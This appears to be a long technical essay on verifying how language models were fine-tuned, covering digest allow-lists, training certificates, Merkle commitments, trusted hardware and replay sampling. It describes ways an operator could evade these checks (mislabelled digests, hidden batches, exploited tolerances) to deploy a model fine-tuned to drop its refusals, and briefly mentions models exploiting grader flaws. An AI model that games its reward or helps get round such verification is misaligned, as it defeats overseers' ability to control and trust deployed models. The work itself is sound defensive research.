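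Other files matter as well, including the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model receives only the numbers, so the same weights can get different input for the same request if the tokenizer changes. PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends Laminator's approach to large language models and hashes the tokenizer separately whenever it records an evaluation or an answer. It also includes a signed report from the GPU on the GPU's own firmware and settings. For a fine-tune, the record can include an adapter and the data. Records of evaluations and answers have no separate entry for an adapter, so anyone using the scheme would have to make sure that the hash of "the model" includes it. The paper reports that, in tests on models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, the system adds less than 11 per cent to the time taken by common operations.

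Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on its settings. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a number called the temperature controls how random the choice is. *Attestable Audits* used temperatures between 0.1 and 0.3, which keep the answers close to the model's most likely ones. At a higher temperature, the model might comply with requests that it refused during the audit. Operators also commonly put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and a model that refuses under one system prompt may comply under another.

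A list entry could therefore be a digest of digests:

d = Hash(Hash(base) ‖ Hash(adapter) ‖ Hash(tokenizer) ‖ Hash(settings))

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. The machine would attest the serving program separately. This closes the adapter loophole, but every change to any part now needs a new approval. A company that lets customers write their own system prompts couldn't list them all. It would need a certificate stating that the evaluator had tried a wide range of prompts, and the list would have to leave that field open.

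### Withdrawing approval

If an evaluator approves a model and later learns of a way to make it comply with almost any request, the list's keeper can delete its entry. Machines that check the current list each time they load a model will then no longer load that one. The operator can't get around this by changing a bit, because the altered file's hash was never on the list.

The delay is harder to deal with. Haldar and colleagues point out that a machine that periodically fetches a list of withdrawn certificates will keep accepting a bad one until the next update. They think checking at every attestation would be very inefficient. Certificates could expire quickly instead, which Sadeghi and Stüble call "simple but unsatisfying". If certificates last a week, a withdrawn model could still start for up to a week, and the keeper has to renew all the remaining certificates weekly.

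A check at loading also does nothing about a model that is already running, which an operator could leave in memory for months. *Attestable Audits* happens to limit this problem, because each user's session gets a fresh TEE that downloads the audit records as it starts. The paper discusses revoking flawed enclave software rather than a model's approval, but both could be checked when the session starts. Its signed answers could also help trigger a withdrawal of approval, since a user who receives a dangerous answer can prove to a regulator which model gave it.

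Operators may not want to reveal which approved model they are running, particularly to a rival company or state. Chen and colleagues show how a machine can prove that its configuration has a valid certificate, and that nobody has withdrawn it, without identifying the configuration. They wrote the method for ordinary software, but the digest could as well be a model's. For withdrawal it works like this:

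1. The machine publishes a commitment C = gᶜ · hʳ, where c is its digest treated as a number, r is a random number that hides c, and g and h are public. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.
2. For a withdrawn digest w, both sides calculate G = C / gʷ, which equals g^(c−w) · hʳ.
3. The machine picks a random number β and sends D = h^(rβ) · G^(−β). The powers of h cancel, leaving D = g^(−β(c−w)).

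If the machine is using the withdrawn configuration, c = w, so D is 1 and the verifier rejects it. Otherwise D looks random because β is random. The machine adds a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated D correctly, which reveals nothing else about c. The machine has to supply a separate D for each withdrawn digest, so the work grows with the length of that list.

Withdrawing approval can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a hospital depends on job A's medical model and the evaluator finds a flaw in it, the hospital loses the model until somebody repairs and retests it. The keeper of the list will therefore be under pressure to delay the withdrawal.

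### How much reviewing would it take?

The list blocks job A until someone evaluates it. Evaluating one fine-tune is not a great burden, but a developer may produce a great many.

In an invented example, a developer makes 300 checkpoints a week and a reviewer spends four hours on each, reading test results, trying some requests by hand and signing the certificate. That takes 1,200 hours a week, or 30 people working 40 hours each. With only 25 reviewers, the developer could get 250 checkpoints approved a week, and the queue would grow by 50. After ten weeks, 500 checkpoints would be waiting, and a new medical fine-tune would wait two weeks for review.

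If the developer also sells fine-tuning as a service, and 10,000 customers each run one job a month, those jobs add about 2,300 new models a week.

| Review time per checkpoint | Reviewers for 300 a week | Reviewers for 2,300 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 | 29 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 230 |
| 40 hours | 300 | 2,300 |

Three hundred a week is not extravagant: Spoczynski and Melara's dozens of model variants a day would come to about as many.

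Computing would cost far less than 30 skilled reviewers, at least for small models. If each test generated 100,000 tokens at the prices in *Attestable Audits*, 300 tests a week would cost $1,740 in enclaves. Because enclaves are slow, this would take about 27 machines running day and night. A fully automatic test could clear the queue, but how safe that would be depends on how reliably the test detects a model like job B's.

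The developer could also list only the models it deploys. Most checkpoints are intermediate saves or failed experiments, and if one in twenty reaches deployment, only 15 of the 300 a week would need review, which two reviewers could handle. But researchers must run the other 285 to find out which are worth keeping, and evaluators must run a model before they can approve it, so some machines will have to load unlisted models. An insider who wanted to use job B's model would look for those machines first. The machines would therefore need other restrictions, such as isolation from outside networks and a limit on chips that prevents them from serving the model widely.

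Reviewers could also save work by approving procedures instead of files. If attested code converts an approved checkpoint to another file format, the new digest could inherit the approval without another review. Compression could qualify too, if evaluators were satisfied that the method preserved refusals. Extending this to fine-tuning would save the most work, because a reviewer could approve one recipe for medical training and let a thousand hospitals use it. The verifier would then need evidence that each hospital's model came from that recipe.

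## What would a certificate of the fine-tuning process have to record?

A process certificate is only useful if its claim is precise enough for somebody to prove it wrong. For a fine-tune, the claim is

W′ = T(W₀, D, C, h, s)

W₀ is the base weights and W′ the fine-tuned ones. D is the training examples in the order the program read them, C is the code, and h is the hyperparameters, the settings the operator chooses, such as the number of passes through the data. The random seed s is the number from which the program generates its random choices. T stands for running the training. Since training is a calculation, the same inputs should give the same W′, provided the machines round numbers the same way.

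In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that governments check large training runs using a similar record, called a training transcript. It contains the hyperparameters, the sequence of data and the weights saved during training. The proposal leaves out small jobs, including fine-tunes, because people can often run them on a few consumer chips that nobody monitors. But an operator whose hardware supports attestation could keep a transcript of a small job too.

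The operator may not want to publish patients' notes or its own code, so the certificate can hold a commitment to each item instead. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that the operator cannot later present different data as the original. A plain hash is binding but hides short entries badly, because anyone could hash every plausible learning rate and see which one matches. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced, add a secret random number called a salt:

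c = Hash(record ‖ salt)

The operator shows the record and the salt only to people it allows to check them.

### Committing to a dataset

If the operator hashed the whole dataset as one file, a verifier would need the entire file to check a single example. A Merkle tree, which Spoczynski and Melara used for the blocks of a model, avoids this. For four examples, the operator builds it as follows:

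1. Hash each example, giving h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. Hash the digests in pairs, giving h₁₂ = Hash(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = Hash(h₃ ‖ h₄).
3. Hash those two together, giving the root R = Hash(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), which goes into the certificate.

To show that example 3 is in the dataset, the operator sends the example with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the example, combines the result with h₄ and then with h₁₂, and checks that this gives R. Doubling the dataset adds one digest to the proof, so proving that one example is in a dataset of 1,000 takes at most ten digests, or 320 bytes.

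*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses commitments that cover the examples, the data's sources and licences, the preprocessing, and counters that enforce a quota for each source.

Showing that an example is *absent* is harder. With an ordinary Merkle tree, the verifier would have to go through every example, and a slightly reworded copy would have a different digest. To help with this, Liu and Sharma add a second, rolling hash of each batch of data to their training records. A verifier can use it to search for a fragment of text, and can ask whether training included or excluded a given example.

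### What each field is for

A certificate has to specify every part of each training step. In a step, the program runs the model on a small batch of examples and uses a loss function to calculate how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss. A procedure called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights.

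Without the digest of the base weights, the verifier would know what training the operator did but not which model the operator started from, and that model might never have refused anything. When Xia and colleagues removed the record field that identifies the base model and settings, their checker no longer detected a swapped base model.

The data field has to cover the examples as the training program read them. Other code may filter out a clinical note, reformat it or cut it short before the tokenizer converts it. If the certificate covers only the original notes, the verifier doesn't know which of them were used in training or what the code added. Balan and colleagues point out that current pipelines don't make this stage fully verifiable. A certificate could narrow the gap by committing to the data before and after preprocessing and to the preprocessing code, so that the verifier can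 repeat the conversion.

The certificate would have to record the order of the training examples, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step left. Without the order, the verifier can't recalculate the result, even with every example. The order can also depend on the machines, since ordinary data-loading software forms different batches when the number of chips changes. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1.6 billion weights that they trained so that anyone could recheck any step. They derive a single sequence of text passages from the seed and the lists of source files before dividing it among the chips.

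If the certificate omits the code, the verifier doesn't know what the program did with the data. The loss function is usually part of the code, but it should have its own entry, because without it a verifier who has the data can't tell whether training made the recorded answers more or less likely.

The learning rate scales each change to the weights. Without it, the verifier can't tell whether the examples changed the model a little or a lot. Operators usually vary the rate during a run, so the certificate needs the whole schedule. In one set-up that Xia and colleagues tested, the rate starts at 0.0002 and declines along a cosine curve.

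The seed fixes random choices such as the order of the data and the starting values of a new LoRA adapter. Without it, nobody can repeat the run. But the seed alone isn't enough, because an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip will produce three different sequences from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues solve this with a generator that calculates the i-th random number directly from the seed and i, so every machine gets the same number. A certificate should therefore record both the generator and the seed.

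Many optimizers keep running averages of earlier gradients, which affect the next update. Restarting from saved weights without these averages will give a different result. Xia and colleagues therefore save the full state at each checkpoint, including the averages, the state of the random number generator, and the position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule. A new fine-tune normally starts with the averages at zero. If the certificate doesn't record the starting state, the verifier can't rule out that earlier, unlisted training was still influencing the run.

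The certificate has to record software versions and chip types because they can change how the arithmetic rounds. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Different chips and software libraries add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same job can produce slightly different weights. Without this record, a verifier who reran the job and got different weights couldn't tell whether the operator or rounding was responsible.

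Finally, the certificate has to include the output digest, which lets the verifier connect the recorded training run to the specific model a machine has loaded.

Early certificates recorded far less than this. In Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, a trusted execution environment supervises training on an untrusted graphics chip and then signs

Hash(Hash(weights) ‖ version number ‖ Hash(dataset) ‖ client's public key)

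The signed message doesn't record the starting weights, code, settings or seed. The trusted environment controlled these during training, so a verifier would have to learn about them from the attestation of the environment's program.

The timing of the commitments also matters, because an operator who wrote the record afterwards could make it fit whatever model it had. In the full version of Xia and colleagues' protocol, the customer and the training company sign and publish the settings and the Merkle root before the run starts. Each step's record includes a hash of the previous step's record, and the company seals the whole chain before it learns which steps the auditor will check.

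### Could a different dataset account for the same weights?

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give a formal definition of what such a record should achieve. If D* is the data that the operator really used and D is the data it reports, a sound protocol has

P(accept | D = D*) ≥ 1 − δ₁ and P(reject | D ≠ D*) ≥ 1 − δ₂

where both error rates, δ₁ and δ₂, are far below one half. They break this down into two conditions. Faithfulness means that the recorded steps really produced the weights: if the operator invents checkpoints that training on D could not have given, the verifier should be able to tell. Uniqueness means that the operator can't find a second dataset that would also lead to the same weights through honest training, even if it spends a long time looking.

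Different training records can correctly account for the same final weights, so a valid record may not show how the model was actually trained. In the simplest case, the operator declares the finished model as the starting point, which leaves no training to explain. For a fine-tune, the verifier can prevent this by requiring a base digest it already knows. It is harder to guard against an operator that designs or arranges examples so that each step moves the weights towards values it has already chosen. Each step would pass a check, but the reported data would not be what originally gave the model its behaviour.

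Choi and colleagues' remedy is to take the choice of order away from the operator:

1. The operator fixes the dataset d₁, …, dₙ and hashes each example.
2. It calculates the seed s = Hash(Hash(d₁) ‖ … ‖ Hash(dₙ) ‖ r), where r is a 32-bit number of its choosing.
3. A public generator turns s into the order of the examples. If the model is new, another generator turns s into its starting weights.
4. The verifier repeats the calculation from the hashes and checks that the training followed that order.

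The operator must fix the data before it learns the order, so it can't know what the weights will be when the program reaches a given example. If it edits even one character to steer the training, the seed changes and the examples are reshuffled. A thousand examples have about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, so searching for two datasets with the same order is infeasible.

The number r is meant to let developers repeat an experiment with a different seed, but it also lets an operator train several times and certify only the result it likes best. A verifier could prevent this by choosing r after the operator has committed to the data.

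Choi and colleagues don't prove that their method guarantees uniqueness. They acknowledge that someone might find examples that push the weights in a chosen direction whatever their order, though they knew of no way to do so. Their definition covers only the data, while Shavit's version of the problem requires the verifier to check the hyperparameters as well. A verifier who cares about refusals needs to check both.

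### The certificates for job A and job B

Suppose jobs A and B each train a LoRA adapter on 1,000 examples, making three passes in batches of eight, for a total of 375 steps per job.

The certificate for job A records that the operator started from the base model the verifier knows and trained it on 1,000 medical notes and textbook passages. The operator used the listed code and settings, took the examples in an order calculated from the examples themselves, and produced the model with digest 51aa. The certificate for job B is identical except that the 1,000 examples are job B's refused requests paired with compliant answers, and the resulting model has digest e0c4.

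The verifier would receive something more like this, with invented digests cut to four characters:

| Field | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| Examples as the program read them (Merkle root) | 3e90 | b72d |
| Preprocessing code and tokenizer | 6d05 | 6d05 |
| Order | From seed 19f4 | From seed c388 |
| Training code | a41b | a41b |
| Loss function | Make the recorded text more likely | Make the recorded text more likely |
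| Learning rate | 0.0002, falling to zero | 0.0002, falling to zero |
| Optimizer state at start | Empty | Empty |
| Software and chip type | 77e2 | 77e2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 51aa | e0c4 |

Both certificates are valid in form, with every field filled in, good signatures, and seeds that follow from their datasets. If the operator did what it recorded, both are also accurate. They differ only in their digests and the seeds calculated from them, and the verifier can learn as little about the data from these as it could about the models from their digests. The operator could add a line calling both datasets medical, but the verifier could not use any of these calculations to check that label.

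Still, the verifier can now ask the operator to reveal what a root commits to. People can read 1,000 training examples, but not billions of weights. These systems don't address whether reading the examples would be enough to predict the model's behaviour. Xia and colleagues treat harmful data as out of scope if the operator has properly committed to it, and Asvadishirehjini and colleagues assume that the data come from honest users.

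### Reinforcement learning

So far the dataset has existed before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data by answering prompts, and a grader scores the answers. Step i looks like this:

outputsᵢ = Sample(Wᵢ₋₁, promptsᵢ, sᵢ)

rewardsᵢ = Grade(promptsᵢ, outputsᵢ)

Wᵢ = Update(Wᵢ₋₁, promptsᵢ, outputsᵢ, rewardsᵢ)

In reinforcement learning, the operator can't hash the outputs beforehand, because they depend on weights that don't exist yet. Choi and colleagues say that this is why their protocol doesn't apply to it.

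The grader also takes over much of the examples' role. If two runs use the same base model, prompts and training code, but one grader rewards refusals and the other rewards compliance, the models will behave very differently. Their certificates would have identical Merkle roots for the prompts, so a verifier who looked only at the prompts would miss the difference. The certificate therefore has to identify the grader.

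For mathematics or programming, the grader may be a short program that a reviewer can read. For most other tasks it is a reward model, a second neural network trained to score answers. The certificate can record the reward model's digest, but the digest does not show which answers the reward model prefers, so the verifier has the same problem with another network. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built a system that ties each score to a particular request, reward model and numerical configuration, because a bare proof that some network calculated a score can be reused in the wrong context. Their comparison proof remained valid after they substituted such details in six different ways, while their own system rejected every substitution they tried. They do not claim that the reward model itself is well trained or aligned.

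Some tasks also need an environment, such as a simulated computer on which the model writes and runs programs. A faulty environment gives misleading rewards. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports that 6.9 per cent of the 14,601 environments checked before training a coding model were invalid. Most of those failed a test of their starting state, before the model had done anything. The researchers froze the list of environments in a manifest, and a certificate could include the digest of such a manifest. Without it, a verifier wouldn't know what the model had to do to earn its rewards.

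The certificate also has to record the sampled outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends saving the version of the grading code and each episode in full: the text the model generated, the tools it called, what the tools returned, and the score from each part of the grader. When a model learns to exploit a flaw in its grader, the total reward rises just as it would for real improvement, but the saved text can reveal the exploit. *FSPO* (2026) similarly links the reported results of a run to records of its source code, configuration, execution and evaluator.

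Large runs add another complication because many machines may generate outputs while others update the weights. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a model with 32 billion weights using outputs from untrusted outside contributors. Each contributor's software computed the SHA-256 digest of the weights it downloaded, and hashed the model's internal activity every 32 tokens as it answered. Trusted machines then checked that the outputs came from the right weights. They also used a seed based on the contributor's address and the step number to recalculate which prompts the contributor should have used, and checked that the rewards lay within set limits.

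A certificate could include all of this, but the checks protected the organisers from the contributors. The organisers' machines updated the weights, and everyone else had to trust those machines. If the operator is the suspect, the verifier also needs evidence about the updates.

A log of a fine-tuning run can pass verification even if the claimed training procedure didn't produce it. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a hash-chained record of every environment action and model update in a reinforcement-learning run. A verifier can replay the actions and confirm that the environment responds as recorded. According to the paper, this shows only that nobody altered the record later and that the environment's responses are reproducible.

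### Attaching the record to a released model

Some developers already publish records of this kind with their models. Donaghy and colleagues released OPEN-1B with its full pre-training dataset, its code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a tool for rechecking any step. The record of the whole run ends in a single hash. A hospital couldn't publish its patients' notes this way, but it could publish the commitments and show the notes to an approved reviewer.

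Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose putting an automatic gate between such records and the machines that use the model:

1. The developer signs a set of claims that includes the model file's digest, so that nobody can reuse the claims for another model.
2. The gate checks the signatures and the digest, rejects file formats that can run hidden code when a program opens them, and scans for malicious software.
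3. It then allows the model through, blocks it, or quarantines it until a person has looked into the problem, and saves a record of the decision.

Six of the claims concern training: the data, the code, the software environment, the hyperparameters, the chips, and a summary of the run with its logs and output digest. Another six concern release, including the results of scans and basic tests and the permissions the model needs. None of the training claims separately covers the base model or the optimizer's starting state, so a verifier of fine-tunes would have to add both. The proposal is a short position paper that describes how to evaluate the gate but reports no results.

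The gate is designed mainly for organisations that download other people's models and worry about tampering in transit. Tan and colleagues concede that scanning files can't fully detect a subtle backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when triggered. Job B's model could pass the gate with a complete set of signed claims, unless the policy also required a test of its refusals or a review of its data. The operator could also write e0c4, the digest of job B's model, in the last field of job A's certificate and sign it. The signature would be valid, and the digest would match the file. To catch this, the verifier needs evidence that training on the listed data produces that model.

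## How can a verifier check that the recorded training really happened?

Repeating the job would expose that forgery, because training the base model 8c1f on job A's data, exactly as the certificate describes, gives 51aa and not e0c4. But the verifier would need the base weights, the patients' notes and suitable chips, and repeating a large run takes as much computation as the original. To avoid some of these demands, the operator can train inside attested hardware, someone can replay only a sample of the steps, or the operator can supply a mathematical proof that it followed the record.

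### Training inside attested hardware

A TEE could run the whole job and sign the certificate itself:

1. The TEE attests the training program, which the verifier has read beforehand.
2. The program loads the base weights, data and settings, and hashes them.
3. It trains the model.
4. It hashes the finished weights, and the TEE signs all the digests together.

The operator can't write e0c4 into job A's certificate, because the program fills in the last field. The signature covers every step, and the verifier doesn't need to see the patients' notes. Akgül and colleagues argue that TEEs alone cannot prove which data an operator used. That is true if the TEE attests only the code it runs, but a program that hashes each batch it trains on also records which data was used.

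The verifier has to read the program closely. For example, if the program can resume from any checkpoint the operator supplies, the operator can train on job B's data elsewhere, load the result halfway through job A and still get a valid signature.

Memory limits which models can be trained inside a TEE. Fully fine-tuning 8 billion weights in a 16-bit format takes 16 GB for the weights, 16 GB for the gradients and 32 GB for the running averages kept by AdamW, a common optimizer. The model's intermediate results need more space. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used processors whose TEEs could hold 16 GB. Of the four models they tested, only ViT-Large, an image model with about 300 million weights, fitted inside. Training it on 2,048 images took 211 seconds in the TEE, compared with 7 seconds on a GPU outside it.

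Much of that gap probably comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, so it is a poor guide to the overhead of training on newer GPUs with built-in TEEs. PAL*M's much smaller overhead with such a GPU is more encouraging. LoRA also saves memory, because only the small adapter needs gradients and running averages. Running a job like A or B on one suitable GPU therefore looks practical. But Jin and colleagues think TEE support is still too inconsistent for models spread over many chips.

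The operator also keeps the machine in its own building, so it can attack the chip for as long as it likes. If it extracts the signing key, it can sign any certificate.

### Replaying part of a run

Alternatively, the operator can train on ordinary chips, save checkpoints and let the verifier test some of them afterwards. Researchers proposed this in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", a way to settle who owns a model. Someone who trained the model can produce the intermediate checkpoints, and a judge can repeat the training between a few of them.

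In 2023 Choi and colleagues adapted the idea to check which data had gone into a model. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. The most reliable check was to retrain a segment between two checkpoints. As this is expensive, they looked for cheaper signs that a segment was suspicious. One was how well the model had memorised a passage d:

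M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

M is high when a model with weights W predicts a passage d unusually well. In honest runs, M was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then faded. This pattern disappeared when the researchers faked checkpoints by blending two others. Testing 1 per cent of the passages this way and checking the order of the data took about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining of segments.

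Retraining can detect undeclared data, which the memorisation test can't find because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5 per cent of one segment's data, the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and retraining that segment gave different weights from those recorded.

However, they acknowledge that their method would miss small direct changes to the weights and a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. An operator might also hide a large movement in the weights by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported. These gaps matter for refusals because Guo and colleagues severely weakened a model's refusals with only 100 examples, which would be a tiny addition to a run of this size.

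### Checking a model in blocks

Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, lets a small TEE check a model too big to fit inside it. Each training step passes data forward through the model's layers, then calculates gradients backward through them. If the verifier has the data that entered a group of layers from the front and the gradients that entered from the back, it can recalculate everything inside that group without the rest of the model.

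AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, such as four neighbouring layers over eight steps. The operator saves the values that pass between groups of layers. It also saves the weights and optimizer state at intervals, and sends the verifier hashes of everything. When the verifier picks a block, the TEE does the following:

1. It loads the block's starting weights and optimizer state, and checks them against the hashes.
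2. It runs the forward pass from the saved input and compares the result with the saved output.
3. It runs the backward pass from the saved gradient and compares again.
4. It updates the weights, repeats this for the block's other steps, and compares the final weights with the saved ones.

The operator calculates the hashes, so it could hash invented values. But each block's output is the next block's input, and the chain starts from a base model and data whose hashes the verifier already has. If the final weights aren't what honest training would produce, at least one block's recorded output must differ from the result of running its calculation on its recorded input.

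Recording all this added 11 to 36 per cent to the training time for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. The records took up 131 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples. Checking one block in the TEE took 21 to 122 seconds, depending on the model and block size. These figures are for a simple optimizer. With AdamW, the added training time for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 21 to 33 per cent in one set-up.

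Jin and colleagues calculated how likely a verifier would be to catch different kinds of cheating in a run of 2,048 examples:

| What the operator did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the examples | 10%, all at the model's input | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

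The operator could pack all the replaced examples into two of the 16 blocks at the model's input. The 97.8 per cent chance of catching this assumes that the verifier makes enough checks to cover a tenth of *all* the blocks but uses them all on the input, which covers about 85 per cent of the input blocks. Checking only a tenth of the *input* blocks would catch it about 19 per cent of the time. In the last row, the operator needs to falsify only one block, so checking half the blocks has a 50 per cent chance of catching it.

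The researchers had in mind a customer who supplies the data and distrusts the company doing the training. In jobs A and B the operator both supplies the data and runs the training, so the verifier would compare the input blocks with the Merkle root that the operator published beforehand. The verifier can then use the same checks to tell whether the operator trained on the data it committed to.

### How many steps should the verifier replay?

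Suppose the operator falsified k steps and the verifier replays each step with probability p. Each falsified step escapes with probability 1 − p. If the choices are independent and every replay of a falsified step reveals it, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Falsified steps (k) | Replay 1% | Replay 5% | Replay 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
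| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of detection doesn't depend on the length of the run. Replaying 1 per cent of the steps is as likely to catch at least one of 300 falsified steps in a run of a million as in a run of 10,000. Sampling therefore suits long runs in which the operator would have to falsify many steps to achieve anything.

A fine-tune such as job A, by contrast, has only 375 steps, so a 1 per cent sample would contain about four. If the operator replaced 100 of the examples used during the run with examples from job B and grouped the replacements together, they would fill 13 batches of eight. The 1 per cent sample would give the verifier a 12 per cent chance of noticing. Raising that to 95 per cent would require replaying about a fifth of the run.

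But there is little reason to sample a job as small as job A, because replaying all of it takes little compute. At the speed Jin and colleagues measured for LoRA on the 8-billion-weight model, its 3,000 training examples (1,000 examples, three times each) would take just over a minute on one GPU. Even a TEE on an ordinary processor could check the whole job in just under four hours (roughly 400 blocks at about 34 seconds each), and several TEEs could share the work.

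The operator could hide a short training run inside a long one. It might train honestly for months and then add job B's examples near the end, so that later training doesn't undo their effect. A verifier could guard against this by replaying a sample of steps from most of the run and every step from the last part. It should also replay any step in which the weights moved unusually far. Otherwise the operator could switch to a different model in one falsified step, which a 1 per cent sample would miss 99 times in 100.

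As in ReplayAudit, the verifier should reveal its choice of steps only after the operator has submitted all its hashes. Jin and colleagues add that even checking other steps earlier could reveal the verifier's habits. The operator must also be prevented from abandoning a run that is about to fail and starting again. Liu and Sharma require the verifier to count an abandoned run as a failure.

Even a low chance of detection may deter some operators. If an operator falsified 13 steps in each of 20 fine-tunes, a verifier replaying 1 per cent of the steps would have a 93 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Jin and colleagues argue that a single detection would permanently destroy trust in a provider. That is a strong deterrent for a company with many customers, but a weaker one for somebody who needs an obedient model only once, for a coup.

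### Checking steps as they happen

AFTUNE has to store enough data to check any block later. Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses checks a few steps during training instead, and so avoids most of that storage. For each update, a recording program on the operator's machine does the following:

1. Before the update, it commits to the weights (using the sketch described earlier), the optimizer state and the batch of data.
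2. After the update, it commits to the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these commitments together with the previous record and a fresh random number for the run, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.
4. If that number is at most 0.01, it repeats the update from the same starting point and compares the results.

The operator must commit to the result of each step before learning whether the program will check that step. Liu and Sharma tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, checking about 1 per cent of updates. When several chips shared the work, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system caught nearly every case in which Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed enough data, by thresholds from earlier research, to plant harmful behaviour. However, they spread the changes evenly over the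 run, which made them easier to catch than changes packed into a few steps.

The system's main weakness is that the recording program runs on a computer the operator controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to protect its signing keys, and assume that the operator can't extract, imitate or alter it. They call their protection for the surrounding Python code "best-effort". These protections may be enough for their public leaderboard of research models, where a cheat gains little. A company or government determined to remove a model's safeguards could put far more work into breaking the program. Running it inside a TEE would make it harder to attack, but the verifier would again have to trust the chip.

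Their mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the sampling formula implies. If the operator finds a change that the sketch can't detect, the public record of a replayed step lets a verifier compare only one randomly chosen weight. With the 40-column sketch from the earlier example, such a change could involve as few as 41 weights. In a model with 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of catching it in a given step is 0.01 × 41 / 2,000,000,000, or about one in five billion. None of the attacks they tried came close to exploiting this weakness, but they haven't ruled out that another attack could.

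### Why honest replays differ

An honest operator's replay may not match its record exactly, even on the same chip. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which they finish can vary between runs. The order affects how the total is rounded, as in the 256 + 1 + 1 example.

To avoid accusing honest operators, the verifier has to allow some difference. Choi and colleagues compare it with how far the weights moved. If a segment starts at W₁, the record says that it ended at W₂, and the replay ends at Ŵ₂, the segment passes when

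‖Ŵ₂ − W₂‖ / ½(‖Ŵ₂ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖) < ε

where ‖ ‖ means distance and ε is the tolerance. If ε is 0.01 and the weights moved by 1 unit, the recorded weights can be about 0.01 units from the replayed ones. An honest operator's errors will point in more or less random directions, but a dishonest operator can choose the direction.

This matters more when the operator cheats a little at every step. Over job A's 375 steps, independent random errors would add up to about 19 (√375) times the size of one error, while deliberate errors in the same direction would add up to 375 times. A verifier that tests each step separately could pass every step. It might do better to add up the differences between recorded and replayed weights across steps and check whether they cancel.

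Jin and colleagues tested whether an operator could hide harmful changes within the tolerance. They searched for the smallest weight changes that would plant a backdoor or force a chosen wrong answer, and found that these were orders of magnitude larger than the replay errors. This is good evidence that an operator couldn't hide a single edit this way, but the team didn't test a change spread over hundreds of blocks. AFTUNE can also check a model's answers, but with 16-bit numbers, rounding errors were large enough to conceal tampering with the values passed between layers. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

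If the operator makes the chips always add in the same order, the verifier needs no tolerance and only has to compare hashes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, estimates that this slows training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass through the attention layers. In some larger set-ups, where several chips share the calculation within each layer, a fixed order can reduce the speed at which they exchange data by 64 to 89 per cent. The verifier also needs matching chips or an exact simulation of them.

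For a small fine-tune, an extra 8 per cent is a modest overhead for an exact answer. Exact answers would also let several parties repeat the same job and compare their results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes schemes of this kind, in which a referee settles disagreements and only one of the parties has to be honest.

Faulty chips can still cause a mismatch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one undetected error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such errors, and a dishonest operator could try to pass off its own changes as hardware errors. This excuse would be much less plausible for job A, which takes minutes, and the verifier could ask for another run.

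### Proving the training mathematically

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator does extra calculation once and produces a short file that anyone can check, usually within seconds. The verifier doesn't see the weights or data and doesn't have to trust the chip's maker. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, proves that each step of a LoRA fine-tune carried out the forward pass, the backward pass and the update correctly.

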